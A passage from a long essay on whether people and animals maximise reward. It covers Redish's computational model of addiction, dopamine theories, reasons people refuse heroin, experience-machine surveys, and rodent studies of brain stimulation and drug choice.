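Enjoyment can also fall with repeated use. Rats make high-pitched calls at about 50 kHz when things seem to be going well, and lower calls at about 22 kHz when they are distressed. *Chronic Fentanyl Self-Administration Generates a Shift toward Negative Affect in Rats* reports that as rats kept taking fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, signs of positive feeling declined and signs of negative feeling increased, even while the drug was acting. The paper compares this with earlier research in which people's liking for fentanyl's effects fell over time to below its starting level.

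### An error that learning cannot cancel

In the temporal-difference rule, a reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it, as the mouse came to expect its cheese. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug produced a prediction error directly, by raising dopamine, whatever the learner expected. He replaced the usual error with

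δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the extra dopamine from the drug, so it is 0 for food. (Redish also discounts r and adjusts for the length of the wait, which makes no difference here.) For a drug, D is positive, and the "max" means δ can never be less than D.

Suppose a meal and a dose of a drug each bring an ordinary reward of r = 1, and the drug also has D = 1. The learning rate α is 0.1, both values start at 0, and nothing of value follows either one.

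| Number of meals or doses | Value of the meal | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

The value of the meal settles at 1, which is what a meal is worth, while the value of the drug rises by at least αD = 0.1 with every dose. This continuing rise depends on the "max". If D were added to the usual error instead, the drug's value would climb to 2 and stop, because the learner would come to expect D like any other reward.

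Redish's own simulations used a much smaller D of 0.025 alongside an ordinary reward of 1. At α = 0.1, it might take 400 doses for a D that small to add 1 to the drug's value. The model can therefore describe a gradual change, in which people start taking the drug because it is rewarding and D slowly makes their use compulsive. A large enough alternative reward can still compete with the drug at any stage, but it has to be larger the longer someone has been using. Redish suggests that this may be why programmes that pay people in vouchers to stay off drugs help some but not all of them.

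Redish's model also changes what we can infer about human motives from an addict's behaviour. After 100 doses, the learner values the drug at 10.34, though each dose still brings a reward of 1. It would usually choose the drug over a natural reward of 5, and so end up with less reward. Even if we counted D as part of the reward, each dose would bring only 2. By contrast, the super-heroin in the earlier example had an r of 100 and its value estimate settled at 100, so someone who believed in reward maximisation could say that the user had discovered how rewarding the drug was.

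Redish contrasts his model with the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users maximise value but give too little weight to the distant benefits of quitting. In his model, addicts no longer maximise reward because the drug has corrupted their estimates of value. If heroin works this way, the fact that people become addicted to it is not evidence that they were pursuing reward all along.

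Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that any value in the brain could grow without limit. Because the brain compensates for repeated doses of a drug in various ways, he tried a version in which dopamine becomes 1% less effective with each dose. The minimum gain of 0.1 then shrinks each time, and the minimum gains add up to no more than about 10. The learner behaved much as before, but its values remained finite.

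### Blocking with drugs

Blocking depends on the first cue leaving almost no prediction error from which the animal could learn about a second cue. If a drug's prediction error can't fall below D, the animal should keep learning about every new cue that comes with the drug. Redish therefore predicted from the model that cocaine would not show blocking.

The results are mixed. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, reported that blocking does occur with cocaine, contrary to the prediction. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested a related consequence of the model, that no dose can be worse than expected because δ is always positive. The title of their paper, *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, describes learning that the model rules out.

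Nicotine gave a different result. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes an experiment with 134 rats that received either food or nicotine. For ten daily sessions, some rats got their reward together with a cue, while others got the reward and the cue separately. In four more sessions, every reward came with both the original cue and a new one. The researchers then measured how much the rats pressed a lever to produce the new cue alone.

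In the food group, rats that had already learned to expect food from the original cue made 59% of their presses on that lever, compared with 69% for the others. This is the usual blocking effect. The nicotine group showed no significant difference, as Redish would expect, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a noisy measurement can hide a real effect.

Extra dopamine can overcome blocking. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues engineered rats so that light would activate their dopamine cells. When the researchers switched these cells on just as an expected reward arrived, the rats learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored. So an artificial prediction error can cause learning, but it is still unclear whether drugs produce one that behaves as Redish supposed.

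Dopamine recordings give him some support. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction*, review experiments in which rats' dopamine response to food shrank as they came to expect it, while their response to cocaine did not shrink, even after long training. But cocaine's effect on dopamine was delayed and drawn out, and was not clearly tied to particular actions. An error signal that arrives late and lasts a long time would be a poor guide to which action caused it. Tests of the same prediction in people have given less clear results, according to *Disordered gambling*.

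This evidence suggests that the strict version of the model is wrong for cocaine, but the general idea that drugs exaggerate prediction errors remains plausible. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises the model by assuming that long-term use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal, and this version does predict blocking with cocaine. None of these blocking experiments used heroin, which may not behave like cocaine. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reports that rats and people appraise the two drugs very differently depending on where they take them, and argues that theories based on dopamine alone can't easily explain this.

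Another weakness of the original model is that the drug always has the highest value when the user chooses it, so users should think they are making the right choice. Many addicts say they are making the wrong one. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, address this by modelling the brain as making decisions at several levels. One level might decide whether to have a cigarette, and a lower one whether to reach for the packet. In their simulations, drugs raise the value of the low-level actions far above the value of the decision to use the drug. In this model, someone can therefore judge a drug harmful and still reach for it, and no single number represents how much they want it.

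### What dopamine carries

Redish treats dopamine as a prediction error, while Robinson and Berridge treat it as the source of "wanting", but the two theories overlap. In Redish's model, dopamine changes the value estimates that determine what the learner pursues, so it produces wanting indirectly, through learning. Redish identifies Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" with the value of a state that the learner could reach.

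The two theories differ about timing. If dopamine only drives learning, an animal that suddenly loses it should keep its existing wants, at least until it learns something new. If dopamine produces the pull itself, the animal should lose interest immediately. The rats without dopamine had presumably eaten every day before the operation, and afterwards they would not eat unaided. This fits Robinson and Berridge's theory better, but it isn't conclusive, because destroying almost all of the dopamine in these regions is drastic and also impairs movement.

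Dopamine may well do both jobs. The Oxford University Press textbook supplement *Does midbrain dopaminergic cell firing encode reward prediction error* concludes that there is no simple way to reconcile the two theories, and that each has support from the kind of experiment its proponents use. A recent review, *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, adds that dopamine signals may differ between parts of the brain and between situations. If so, "the dopamine signal" might not be a single quantity, and asking whether people maximise it would make little sense.

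Long-term use complicates both theories. *Altered Accumbal Dopamine Terminal Dynamics Following Chronic Heroin Self-Administration* concludes that prolonged heroin use reduces dopamine function in rats. An earlier study by the same group appears to conflict with this, but it used half the dose and recorded from a different part of the nucleus accumbens, so the effect may depend on dose and region. Keiflin and Janak describe a similar result with cocaine, in which rats that had greatly increased their intake showed much smaller dopamine responses to drug cues. We would not expect this from either a growing prediction error or a growing "wanting" signal. Both theories may describe how addiction develops, or how people relapse after a break, better than they describe daily use by someone who is already addicted.

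### Reward and relief

People who depend on opioids also take them to end withdrawal. In *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement*, Chaudun, Python and colleagues (2024) found that, in mice, the cells responsible for fentanyl's initial appeal are largely different from those responsible for the misery of withdrawal.

The researchers removed mu-opioid receptors from one brain region at a time. Removing them from the ventral tegmental area reduced the dopamine response to fentanyl by 66%, and mice no longer came to prefer the place where they had received an opioid, but they still went through withdrawal. Removing the receptors from the central amygdala, a region involved in fear and pain, greatly reduced the frantic jumping that mice show in withdrawal, but not the time they spent immobile. When the researchers used light to activate the amygdala cells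 that carry these receptors, mice learned to press a lever to pause the light.

The two circuits are not completely independent. *CRHCeA→VTA inputs inhibit the positive ensembles to induce negative effect* describes connections from the amygdala that suppress the reward cells during opiate withdrawal. Chaudun and colleagues also did not measure pleasure. A mouse that returns to a place or presses a lever may want the drug without liking it, so their first circuit is better described as one for seeking opioids than for enjoying them.

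Relief makes it harder to tell whether someone wants a drug more than they enjoy it. Suppose withdrawal puts a user at −5 on a scale of how good they feel, and a dose brings them back to 0. They might report no pleasure, but they feel 5 points better, so a hedonist can explain why they took it. Many long-term users who say they no longer enjoy heroin could be taking it for this relief.

Relief from withdrawal can't easily account for all of these cases. Robinson and Berridge point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms can be modest and brief. Lamb's volunteers were not obviously seeking relief either. If a dose had taken them from −5 to 0, we would expect them to notice, but their ratings showed no benefit from the lowest dose.

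### A gap in both directions

If the reward signal is the prediction error, it would be odd to expect people to maximise it. A mouse that maximised prediction error would lose interest in cheese once the cheese arrived reliably, and would look for surprises instead. Someone who refuses heroin is turning down a very large prediction error, but that error is only a correction to their expectations, and nobody in this debate thinks people's goal is to have their expectations corrected.

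If the signal is pleasure, the refusal is more significant, because people plainly care about pleasure. A person who turns down a first dose may be giving up more pleasure than anything else that day would bring. Whether they are acting against a desire for pleasure depends on what they believe about the drug and its later harms.

Experienced users can show the opposite pattern from people who refuse heroin. They may pursue a drug whose pleasure has faded, or work for a dose too small to enjoy, so they seek it more than their pleasure would predict. A hedonist can attribute the refusal to fear of addiction and the addict's use to a malfunction, and either explanation could be correct. But addiction can't then also be proof that people wanted pleasure, because users who no longer enjoy heroin aren't maximising pleasure either.

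## Why people refuse heroin they have never tried

Someone who cares only about the reward signal can still have good reason to refuse heroin. Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 2 a day, while heroin brings 10 a day for three days and then −5 a day forever. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before, so ordinary life forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The three good days on heroin are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, but the bad days after them are worth −5 × 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = −36.45. Heroin is therefore worth about −9.4 overall, and a reward maximiser who knew these numbers would refuse it.

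With γ = 0.5, the bad days hardly count and the same maximiser accepts:

| Discount factor | Ordinary life | Real heroin | Clean super-heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16.25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | −9.4 | 100 |

The learner refuses heroin if its discount factor γ is above about 0.81, the point where γ³ = 8/15. This threshold also depends on how long the good days last, and would be about 0.98 if they lasted a month.

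Most people who try heroin don't become addicted, but a maximiser might still refuse it. Robinson and Berridge's lowest figure for the risk of addiction was 25%. Suppose someone who escapes addiction gets one day at 10 and then goes back to ordinary life, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Trying heroin is then worth 0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 9.35, or just under 19, which is less than the 20 that ordinary life is worth without it.

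Clean super-heroin brings a reward of 10 a day for ever. Every day on it is better than an ordinary day, so a reward maximiser would accept it at any discount factor. The argument therefore depends on whether people would accept the clean version.

### Reasons for refusing

Most people think heroin is dangerous. In 2014, 83.1% of Americans aged 12 or older saw great risk in trying it, according to SAMHSA (2015), the US government agency for substance abuse and mental health. The risk of arrest seems to matter much less. In a Zogby poll publicised by the campaign group Common Sense for Drug Policy (2008), 99% of 1,028 likely voters said they would be unlikely to use hard drugs such as heroin or cocaine if these were legal. Reason's *Survey Says…* (1990), based on 1,401 telephone interviews, similarly reported that fewer than 1% of people who had never used cocaine would be likely to try it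 if it were legal.

If about 17% of people don't see great risk in trying heroin and only about 1% would consider using hard drugs, most of that 17% must have another reason to refuse, or think a moderate risk is reason enough. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different groups in different years. People may also overestimate their own resolve. Reason's *Do You Like Coke and Smack?* suggests that many who are sure they could resist legal drugs are less sure that their neighbours could.

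People may also refuse heroin because it conflicts with other innate drives. Byrnes thinks that the brain's reward function has many terms, including terms for pain, for curiosity and for feeling liked or admired. In 2025 a commenter asked him about a captured revolutionary who chooses to die under torture rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes replied that social rewards are real rewards, and that the prisoner will do whatever seems most motivating once these are weighed against the pain. Someone who refuses heroin might be weighing rewards in a similar way. If they gained 10 in pleasure from a dose but lost 6 in other people's approval and 3 in company, the total would be 1, which is less than an ordinary day. In that case the person is still choosing the larger reward, and we would expect them to accept clean super-heroin, because its 10 a day is what remains after any such losses.

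People may also be wrong about what heroin would bring. Most people learn almost everything they know about it from warnings, and the learner that chose between work, friends and the drug refused the drug because its estimate of the drug's value, based on hearsay, was −3. *Preference discovery* (2025), an online experiment, shows how such an error can last. The experimenters decided how much each of several fictitious goods was worth to the participants, who began with guesses and could improve them by trying the goods. The participants eventually learned most of these values but not all, and they tried new goods less often as time went on, so even people working for a known kind of payoff can leave a good option untried.

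Some people may refuse because they are afraid of becoming someone else. L. A. Paul discusses such decisions in *Transformative Experience*. As Friedman (2015) summarises the problem, people can't know what certain experiences are like until they have them, so it is unclear how they could rationally decide to have one. This is a problem for anyone who decides by imagining how each option would feel. A strict maximiser would only need to know that the signal will be 10 instead of 2, and wouldn't mind being a different person when it arrives. So this kind of refusal is evidence against maximisation, unless the person's real fear is that their future self will be miserable.

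Turner and Byrnes favour the last explanation, that past learning has attached people to friends, work and other things in the world. These attachments give people a reason to refuse heroin only if it threatens those things. Turner and Byrnes should expect most people to take a clean drug that left their friendships, work and character exactly as they were, since both accept that people care somewhat about feeling good. Refusing that drug would be puzzling on almost any view, so a drug that raises the signal but takes away a person's friends is the revealing case. The heroin comment describes a drug of this kind, because people who grew up on super-heroin would want little else.

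### The mathematician's drug

In 2025, another commenter asked Byrnes about a drug that would make a mathematician feel as though they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The commenter thought a mathematician would probably refuse the drug, and asked what kind of learning could lead to that refusal.

Byrnes answered that people have no innate reward for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He guessed that mathematicians wanted to prove it because doing so would satisfy their curiosity and win them admiration, which are both innately rewarding. He then changed the offer in several ways:

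- If a pill promised the experience of working out something important and being admired for it, he expected the mathematician to accept, on the assumption that they would solve some other problem instead.
- If it gave them only a false memory of the proof, they would refuse, because the curiosity and the admiration would be missing.
- If it gave them the same good feeling without either of these, they would say that it sounded like cocaine and refuse.
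- If someone secretly told them the proof and let them take the credit, some would accept. Others would not, because they aren't motivated by admiration that they would get under false pretences.

These are guesses about what people would say, and someone who thinks people maximise reward could accept some of them. The mathematician who takes the first pill expects to do some real mathematics, and might well refuse it if they knew they would only seem to be working something out. The comparison with cocaine also reintroduces the drug's ordinary harms, and foreseeing those could explain that refusal.

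The commenter then suggested a better case, which has no drug-like pleasure in it. Two buttons each make a rabbit disappear and erase your memory of the choice, but one of them makes the rabbit disappear painfully. Nearly everyone would presumably choose the painless button, although they would feel the same afterwards in either case. Byrnes's explanation resembles Schlick's, in that predicting one's later feelings is only one of the things that can make an idea seem good or bad now. (The commenter drew a different conclusion, that such concerns come from evolution rather than from learning within a lifetime.)

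Both buttons lead to the same later reward, so a maximiser could also choose the painless one to break the tie. Adding a piece of chocolate to the painful button removes the tie. Someone who still spares the rabbit gives up some later pleasure for the sake of something they will never remember, like the dying woman who signs her bequest knowing she will forget it.

### The experience machine

The best-known case of this kind is from *The Experience Machine*, in which Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, but would believe that the experiences were really happening. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life. He suggested that they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to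 be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. He noted that some people see psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others take them in the hope of reaching a deeper reality.

In a later version, from 1989, he considered the reply that people want only the pleasant feeling of being connected to the world. The machine could supply that feeling too, so wanting it can't explain why they refuse the machine. He argued that someone who enjoys being loved enjoys it because they believe they are loved, and they want that belief to be true.

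Nozick also pointed out that most people would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets less happy, even if it contained slightly less happiness in total. A maximiser who discounts future rewards has the opposite preference. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 over three successive periods are worth 5.23, while the same rewards in reverse order are worth 5.61.

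A heroin user knows roughly what is going on, whereas a person in the machine has false beliefs about nearly everything. Someone might therefore refuse the machine because they hate being deceived, without having that objection to heroin.

### What happens when the question changes

Nozick didn't test his guess about what most people would choose, but several researchers have. When Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, 66 of them (84%) preferred reality, as Weijers (2013) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*

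Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger tells you that you have spent your whole life inside a machine and asks whether you want to leave. Some students learned nothing about their real lives, some read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

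Weijers tried to keep familiarity from favouring either real life or life in an experience machine. He asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked American adults about a machine for themselves, and some of them read that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines.

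| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in it, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already in it, really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in it, really rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, who is happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
| For Boris, who is equally happy in both | 81 adults | 10% |
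| For oneself, 2018 wording | 140 adults | 42% |
| For oneself, family and friends already in machines | 101 adults | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. His groups were small, so an even split had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed scenario, but that figure covers only the students who were told that their real life was in prison.

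His results are awkward for Nozick, but they don't support the view that people maximise pleasure. Half of the students turned down life as a multimillionaire in Monaco, which most of them would presumably have enjoyed more. Turner and Byrnes could say that these students were attached to the people and places they knew, and cared little that a computer had produced them. Someone who thinks people maximise pleasure could answer that the students didn't trust the offer. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds risk aversion to his list of explanations.

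The 2018 survey gives some support to the idea of attachment. Acceptance rose by 26 percentage points when family and friends had already gone, although the machine offered the same pleasures as before. But life outside the machine had also become lonelier and so less pleasant, as a hedonist would point out.

The answers about Boris are easier to interpret. Weijers's changes raised acceptance by about 40 points compared with Nozick's scenario. About 16 of these points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from asking people to choose for a stranger, and 12 from having the stranger already spend half his time in the machine. With these changes, a small majority recommended the machine when it offered much more pleasure, but when it offered no more, 73 of Rowland's 81 respondents recommended reality. Rowland concludes that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality,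 and that enough extra pleasure can outweigh the latter.

Rowland didn't give his respondents the option of saying that the two lives were equally good, as a convinced hedonist would think. But he asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. His result shows that people care about something besides pleasure, but not that they would give up pleasure to get it, because Boris lost no pleasure by choosing reality.

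The option most like clean super-heroin in these surveys is an experience pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, perhaps as cocaine or amphetamines do, and Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 53% of people would accept it, while 29% would accept an experience machine. This fits the idea that people object less to artificial pleasure when they can keep everything else. But 47% still didn't accept the pill, and it is hard to say why without knowing what harms they imagined.

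### How far to trust the answers

About 34% of those who refused the machine in Weijers's original survey gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the chance of a malfunction. Without them, about 44 of the 66 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so 77% of the remaining students still prefer reality. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain the whole result, at least among these students. Philosophers were no better at following the instructions in another study, where 46% of those who chose reality either ignored part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people.

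In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, Rawlette (2010) argues that telling people to ignore a drawback doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting their reaction. She thinks they need concrete details that would make the drawback irrelevant. This applies strongly to heroin, because someone who has heard warnings about it since childhood may still recoil from a "clean" version even if they fully accept the description.

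Rawlette's point is a good reason not to treat the refusal as a considered judgement that pleasure isn't everything. But it also suggests that people don't choose simply by how much pleasure they expect. If someone believes the drug would bring them more pleasure than anything else and still recoils from it, their desire hasn't followed their belief, as Turner and Byrnes would predict.

People also don't always do what they say they would. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who fill in a questionnaire aren't in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an advantage, since calm people may judge better what is good for them, but it makes their answers a worse guide to what they would actually do. Several of the surveys also asked what would be *best* for someone, which is a question about well-being. A person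 could think that the machine would be best for them and still refuse it, for example because their children need them.

The surveys can show that people's stated choices depend on more than the amount of pleasure on offer, but not how much of a real reward signal people would give up. The share of people who chose the same machine ranged from 16% to 68%, depending on how the researchers described it and what they said about family and friends.

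### A more informative question

A better survey would describe a drug with an invented name that raises the reward signal from 2 a day to 10 a day for life, after allowing for every loss. It would explain in detail why the drug is safe, as Rawlette recommends, and would ask people how good they expect to feel on it. The researchers could then concentrate on those who believed the description. Different groups would read different versions:

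| Reason for refusing real heroin | Drug changes nothing else | Drug takes the place of friends and work | Drug changes personality but leaves friends and work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight of harm, other innate drives, or hearsay | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fear of becoming someone else | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Attachment to friends and work | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

The explanations in the top row are all compatible with maximising reward, and a few more versions could distinguish between them. If people accepted the drug under its invented name but refused it when it was called heroin in the same description, the reason would probably be hearsay. Removing only the medical harms of real heroin, or only the loneliness and disapproval, would show which mattered more.

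The researchers should also vary the size of the reward. A strict maximiser would trade friends and work for a signal of 2.1 a day, since that is more than 2. Someone with strong attachments might refuse 10 but accept 100. The most useful result would be the amount at which each person changed their mind, because many people probably care partly about the signal and partly about other things.

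## What people and animals do once the reward can be triggered directly

The learner that chose between work, friends and the drug refused the drug until someone forced a dose on it, and then chose it every day. If people and animals learn this way, a little exposure should be enough to end their refusal, and they should then keep triggering the reward. Researchers have tested this with electrodes, laser light and heroin. Exposure often changes what an animal or a person chooses, but how much depends heavily on the alternatives, the setting and the individual.

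### Rats and mice with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner built the first real version of the button at McGill University, described in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area* (1954). They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. They soon stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. However, the rats had little else to do in the box. The current also excited every kind of cell near the electrode, so the experiment couldn't show which signal the rats were working for.

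Researchers can now target dopamine cells more selectively by making them light-sensitive, as in the blocking experiment, and letting an animal stimulate them by switching on a laser. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, did this with 43 mice. Each reward was 30 short bursts of laser light, and a mouse could earn up to 80 rewards in a two-hour session. The mice were soon earning all 80 within the first hour, and they kept working when each reward took three lever presses instead of one. A month after their last session, they still pressed for a light that had accompanied the laser, although the laser was now off. Mice without the engineered dopamine cells never developed a habit of pressing the lever.

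Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press to stimulate a neighbouring group of dopamine cells. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing, as if to keep the stimulation at a steady rate. A strict maximiser would seek as much stimulation as it could get, though the effort of pressing might also have limited the mice.

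So far, this is what the toy learner would lead us to expect. The mice differed much more once the reward had a cost. In the 2015 experiment, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet, which was strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar altogether. Some mice gave up more than 80% of their stimulation and others less than 20%, with only one mouse in between. The same team has since repeated the test with more mice, and with cocaine in place of the laser:

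| Reward | Experiment | Mice that persisted despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | 5 of 22 |
| Cocaine | Pascoli and colleagues, 2022 | 8 of 35 |
| Direct dopamine stimulation | Pascoli and colleagues, 2026 | 52 of 124 |

The second row comes from Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, and the third from Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*. About 23% of the mice persisted for cocaine and 42% for direct stimulation, although the shock in the 2026 experiment was slightly stronger. The mice also had different histories, so the gap may not be exact, but it suggests that more animals persist when they can trigger the reward more directly.

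It is hard to tell in advance which mice will persist, since those that did in the cocaine experiments had not taken more of the drug beforehand. Part of the difference seems to depend on how the brain responds to the dopamine signal. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports that persisting mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in weighing options, to the dorsal striatum. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, they began to press compulsively. Weakening the connections in persisting mice had the opposite effect.

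### A drop of fat or a burst of dopamine

A mouse with only one lever gives up nothing by pressing it, unlike the person in the heroin example. In the 2026 experiment, Pascoli and colleagues therefore let mice choose between an artificial reward and a drop of a tasty fat solution. The artificial reward was either weak stimulation, with 2 bursts of laser light, or strong stimulation, with 30. The mice were not hungry and had already learned what each lever delivered.

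| Artificial reward | Preferred the fat | No clear preference | Preferred the artificial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stimulation (68 mice) | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Strong stimulation (27 mice) | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Low dose of cocaine (25 mice) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| High dose of cocaine (49 mice) | 22 | 0 | 27 |

The 27 mice in the second row had all tried the weak stimulation first. Fourteen switched their preference from the fat to the stimulation when it became stronger, seven had preferred the stimulation all along, and six kept choosing the fat.

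More trials without stronger stimulation made no such difference. Another 29 mice had at least 500 further trials with the weak stimulation over a month, and none came to prefer it. Those that had been undecided moved slightly towards the fat. An ordinary learning model whose value estimate has settled fits this result better than Redish's model, in which each dose raises the drug's value.

The researchers also measured dopamine as the mice worked. A light or a sound signalled each lever, and a mouse's preference correlated with the difference between its dopamine responses to the two cues (r = 0.55), but not reliably with the dopamine that followed the rewards. The mice were almost genetically identical, and the laser released about as much dopamine in those that preferred it as in those that preferred the fat.

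Under the temporal-difference rule, the response to the announcement reflects the value estimate. The mice thus chose by what they had come to expect from each lever, and the same artificial signal had left different mice with different expectations. This result is consistent with Turner and Byrnes's view that stored values guide choice. But it doesn't refute the hedonist, because dopamine is probably not pleasure and some mice may have enjoyed the fat more.

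When the researchers added a risk of shock to the strong stimulation, 18 of 27 mice that had preferred it to the fat switched to the fat. In those 18, the dopamine response to the cue for stimulation fell but remained at least as high as the response to the cue for fat, which may help explain why animals relapse. Even among mice that kept seeking stimulation despite shocks when they had no alternative, 10–15% took the fat once it was available.

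### Heroin against sugar and company

These mice chose between fat and either cocaine or a laser. Serge Ahmed's group in Bordeaux has run similar choices with heroin. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* describes the group's basic method. Eight times a day, 43 rats chose between two levers, one giving an infusion of cocaine and the other 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day they sampled both levers twice before choosing. In experiments of this kind, only about 15% of rats prefer cocaine, however much of it they have taken before.

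*Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) reports a different result for heroin. At first, 11% of rats preferred heroin to the sweet water. After several weeks of six to nine hours' daily access to heroin, the share rose with the amount taken, reaching 51% among the heaviest users. The increase lasted after the rats had recovered from acute withdrawal, so they were not choosing heroin only to stop feeling ill.

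This is probably the closest experimental match to the commenter's prediction that people with a heroin device might behave as if they wanted heroin. Long exposure made rats more than four times as likely to prefer the drug, yet about half of the heaviest users still chose sweet water with no calories. In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, rats given a choice between heroin and food chose heroin about half the time on average, but 11 of them clearly preferred heroin and 6 clearly preferred food.

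Another rat's company can compete with drugs even better than sugar can. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and their colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) gave rats one lever for a drug infusion and another that opened a door to a second rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). The paper *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports the same preference across types of drug, doses and lengths of abstinence. The preference weakened if the rats had to wait for their companion or got a shock for choosing it.

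Choosing company also limited the later growth of craving. Rats that simply lost access to methamphetamine pressed for it more as the weeks passed. In a half-hour test, females made about 25 presses on the first day and 38 on day 45, while males went from about 15 to 32. Among rats that had given up the drug for company, females went only from about 19 to 27 and males from about 20 to 25, which was not a reliable increase. *Operant Social Reward Decreases Incubation of Heroin Craving* (2019) reports a similar benefit after 12 days of heroin training.

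The size of the dose may explain much of why these rats chose company over heroin. Rats that can take heroin freely tend to take several infusions in a burst, but these rats had to choose between company and a single infusion. In *A procedure to identify persistent and effort‐independent individual differences*, D'Ottavio, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of access. When rats chose between one infusion and a minute with another rat, they strongly preferred company. When they chose between five minutes of free access to heroin and five minutes of company, some strongly preferred heroin and others did not. Changing the amount of work that heroin required did not affect this split. The rats that preferred heroin tended to be those that had taken more of it, in bursts, and had sought it more during abstinence.

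The toy learner can accommodate this. If a visit is worth 2 and a single infusion is worth 1.5, the learner's estimate for the infusion will stop at 1.5, so it will choose the visit however many infusions it has had. If a burst of infusions is worth 4, a few bursts will change its choice, but a rat that gets only 1.8 from a burst will keep choosing the visit.

Animals sometimes choose a drug over company or food. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats chose alcohol almost exclusively, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger and however long the visit lasted. In *Effects of heroin on rat prosocial behavior* (2019), rats could take a reward or free a trapped cagemate. Rats that had been taking sugar kept freeing the cagemate, while rats that had been taking heroin took more heroin. In an early experiment described in *Preclinical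 Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, monkeys had to choose between cocaine and their only source of food. For eight days they chose cocaine almost every time, and they lost 6–10% of their body weight.

The same animal may also choose differently in another setting. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews experiments in which rats took more heroin, and worked harder for it, when they lived in the test cage than when they were moved there for each session. With cocaine it was the other way round. In *Choosing under the influence*, Vandaele, Cantin and colleagues found that rats mostly preferred saccharin to either drug if they had to choose while sober. The researchers attribute much of the effect of setting to whether the last dose still affects how appealing the alternatives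 are when the rat chooses.

### People with electrodes

According to the forum post *Are wireheads happy?*, people and animals with electrodes in the brain's reward centre get upset when they lose the stimulation and "will do anything to get it back". That is a fair description of some rats, but the evidence from people comes from a few patients, all of them ill, who did not all behave the same way.

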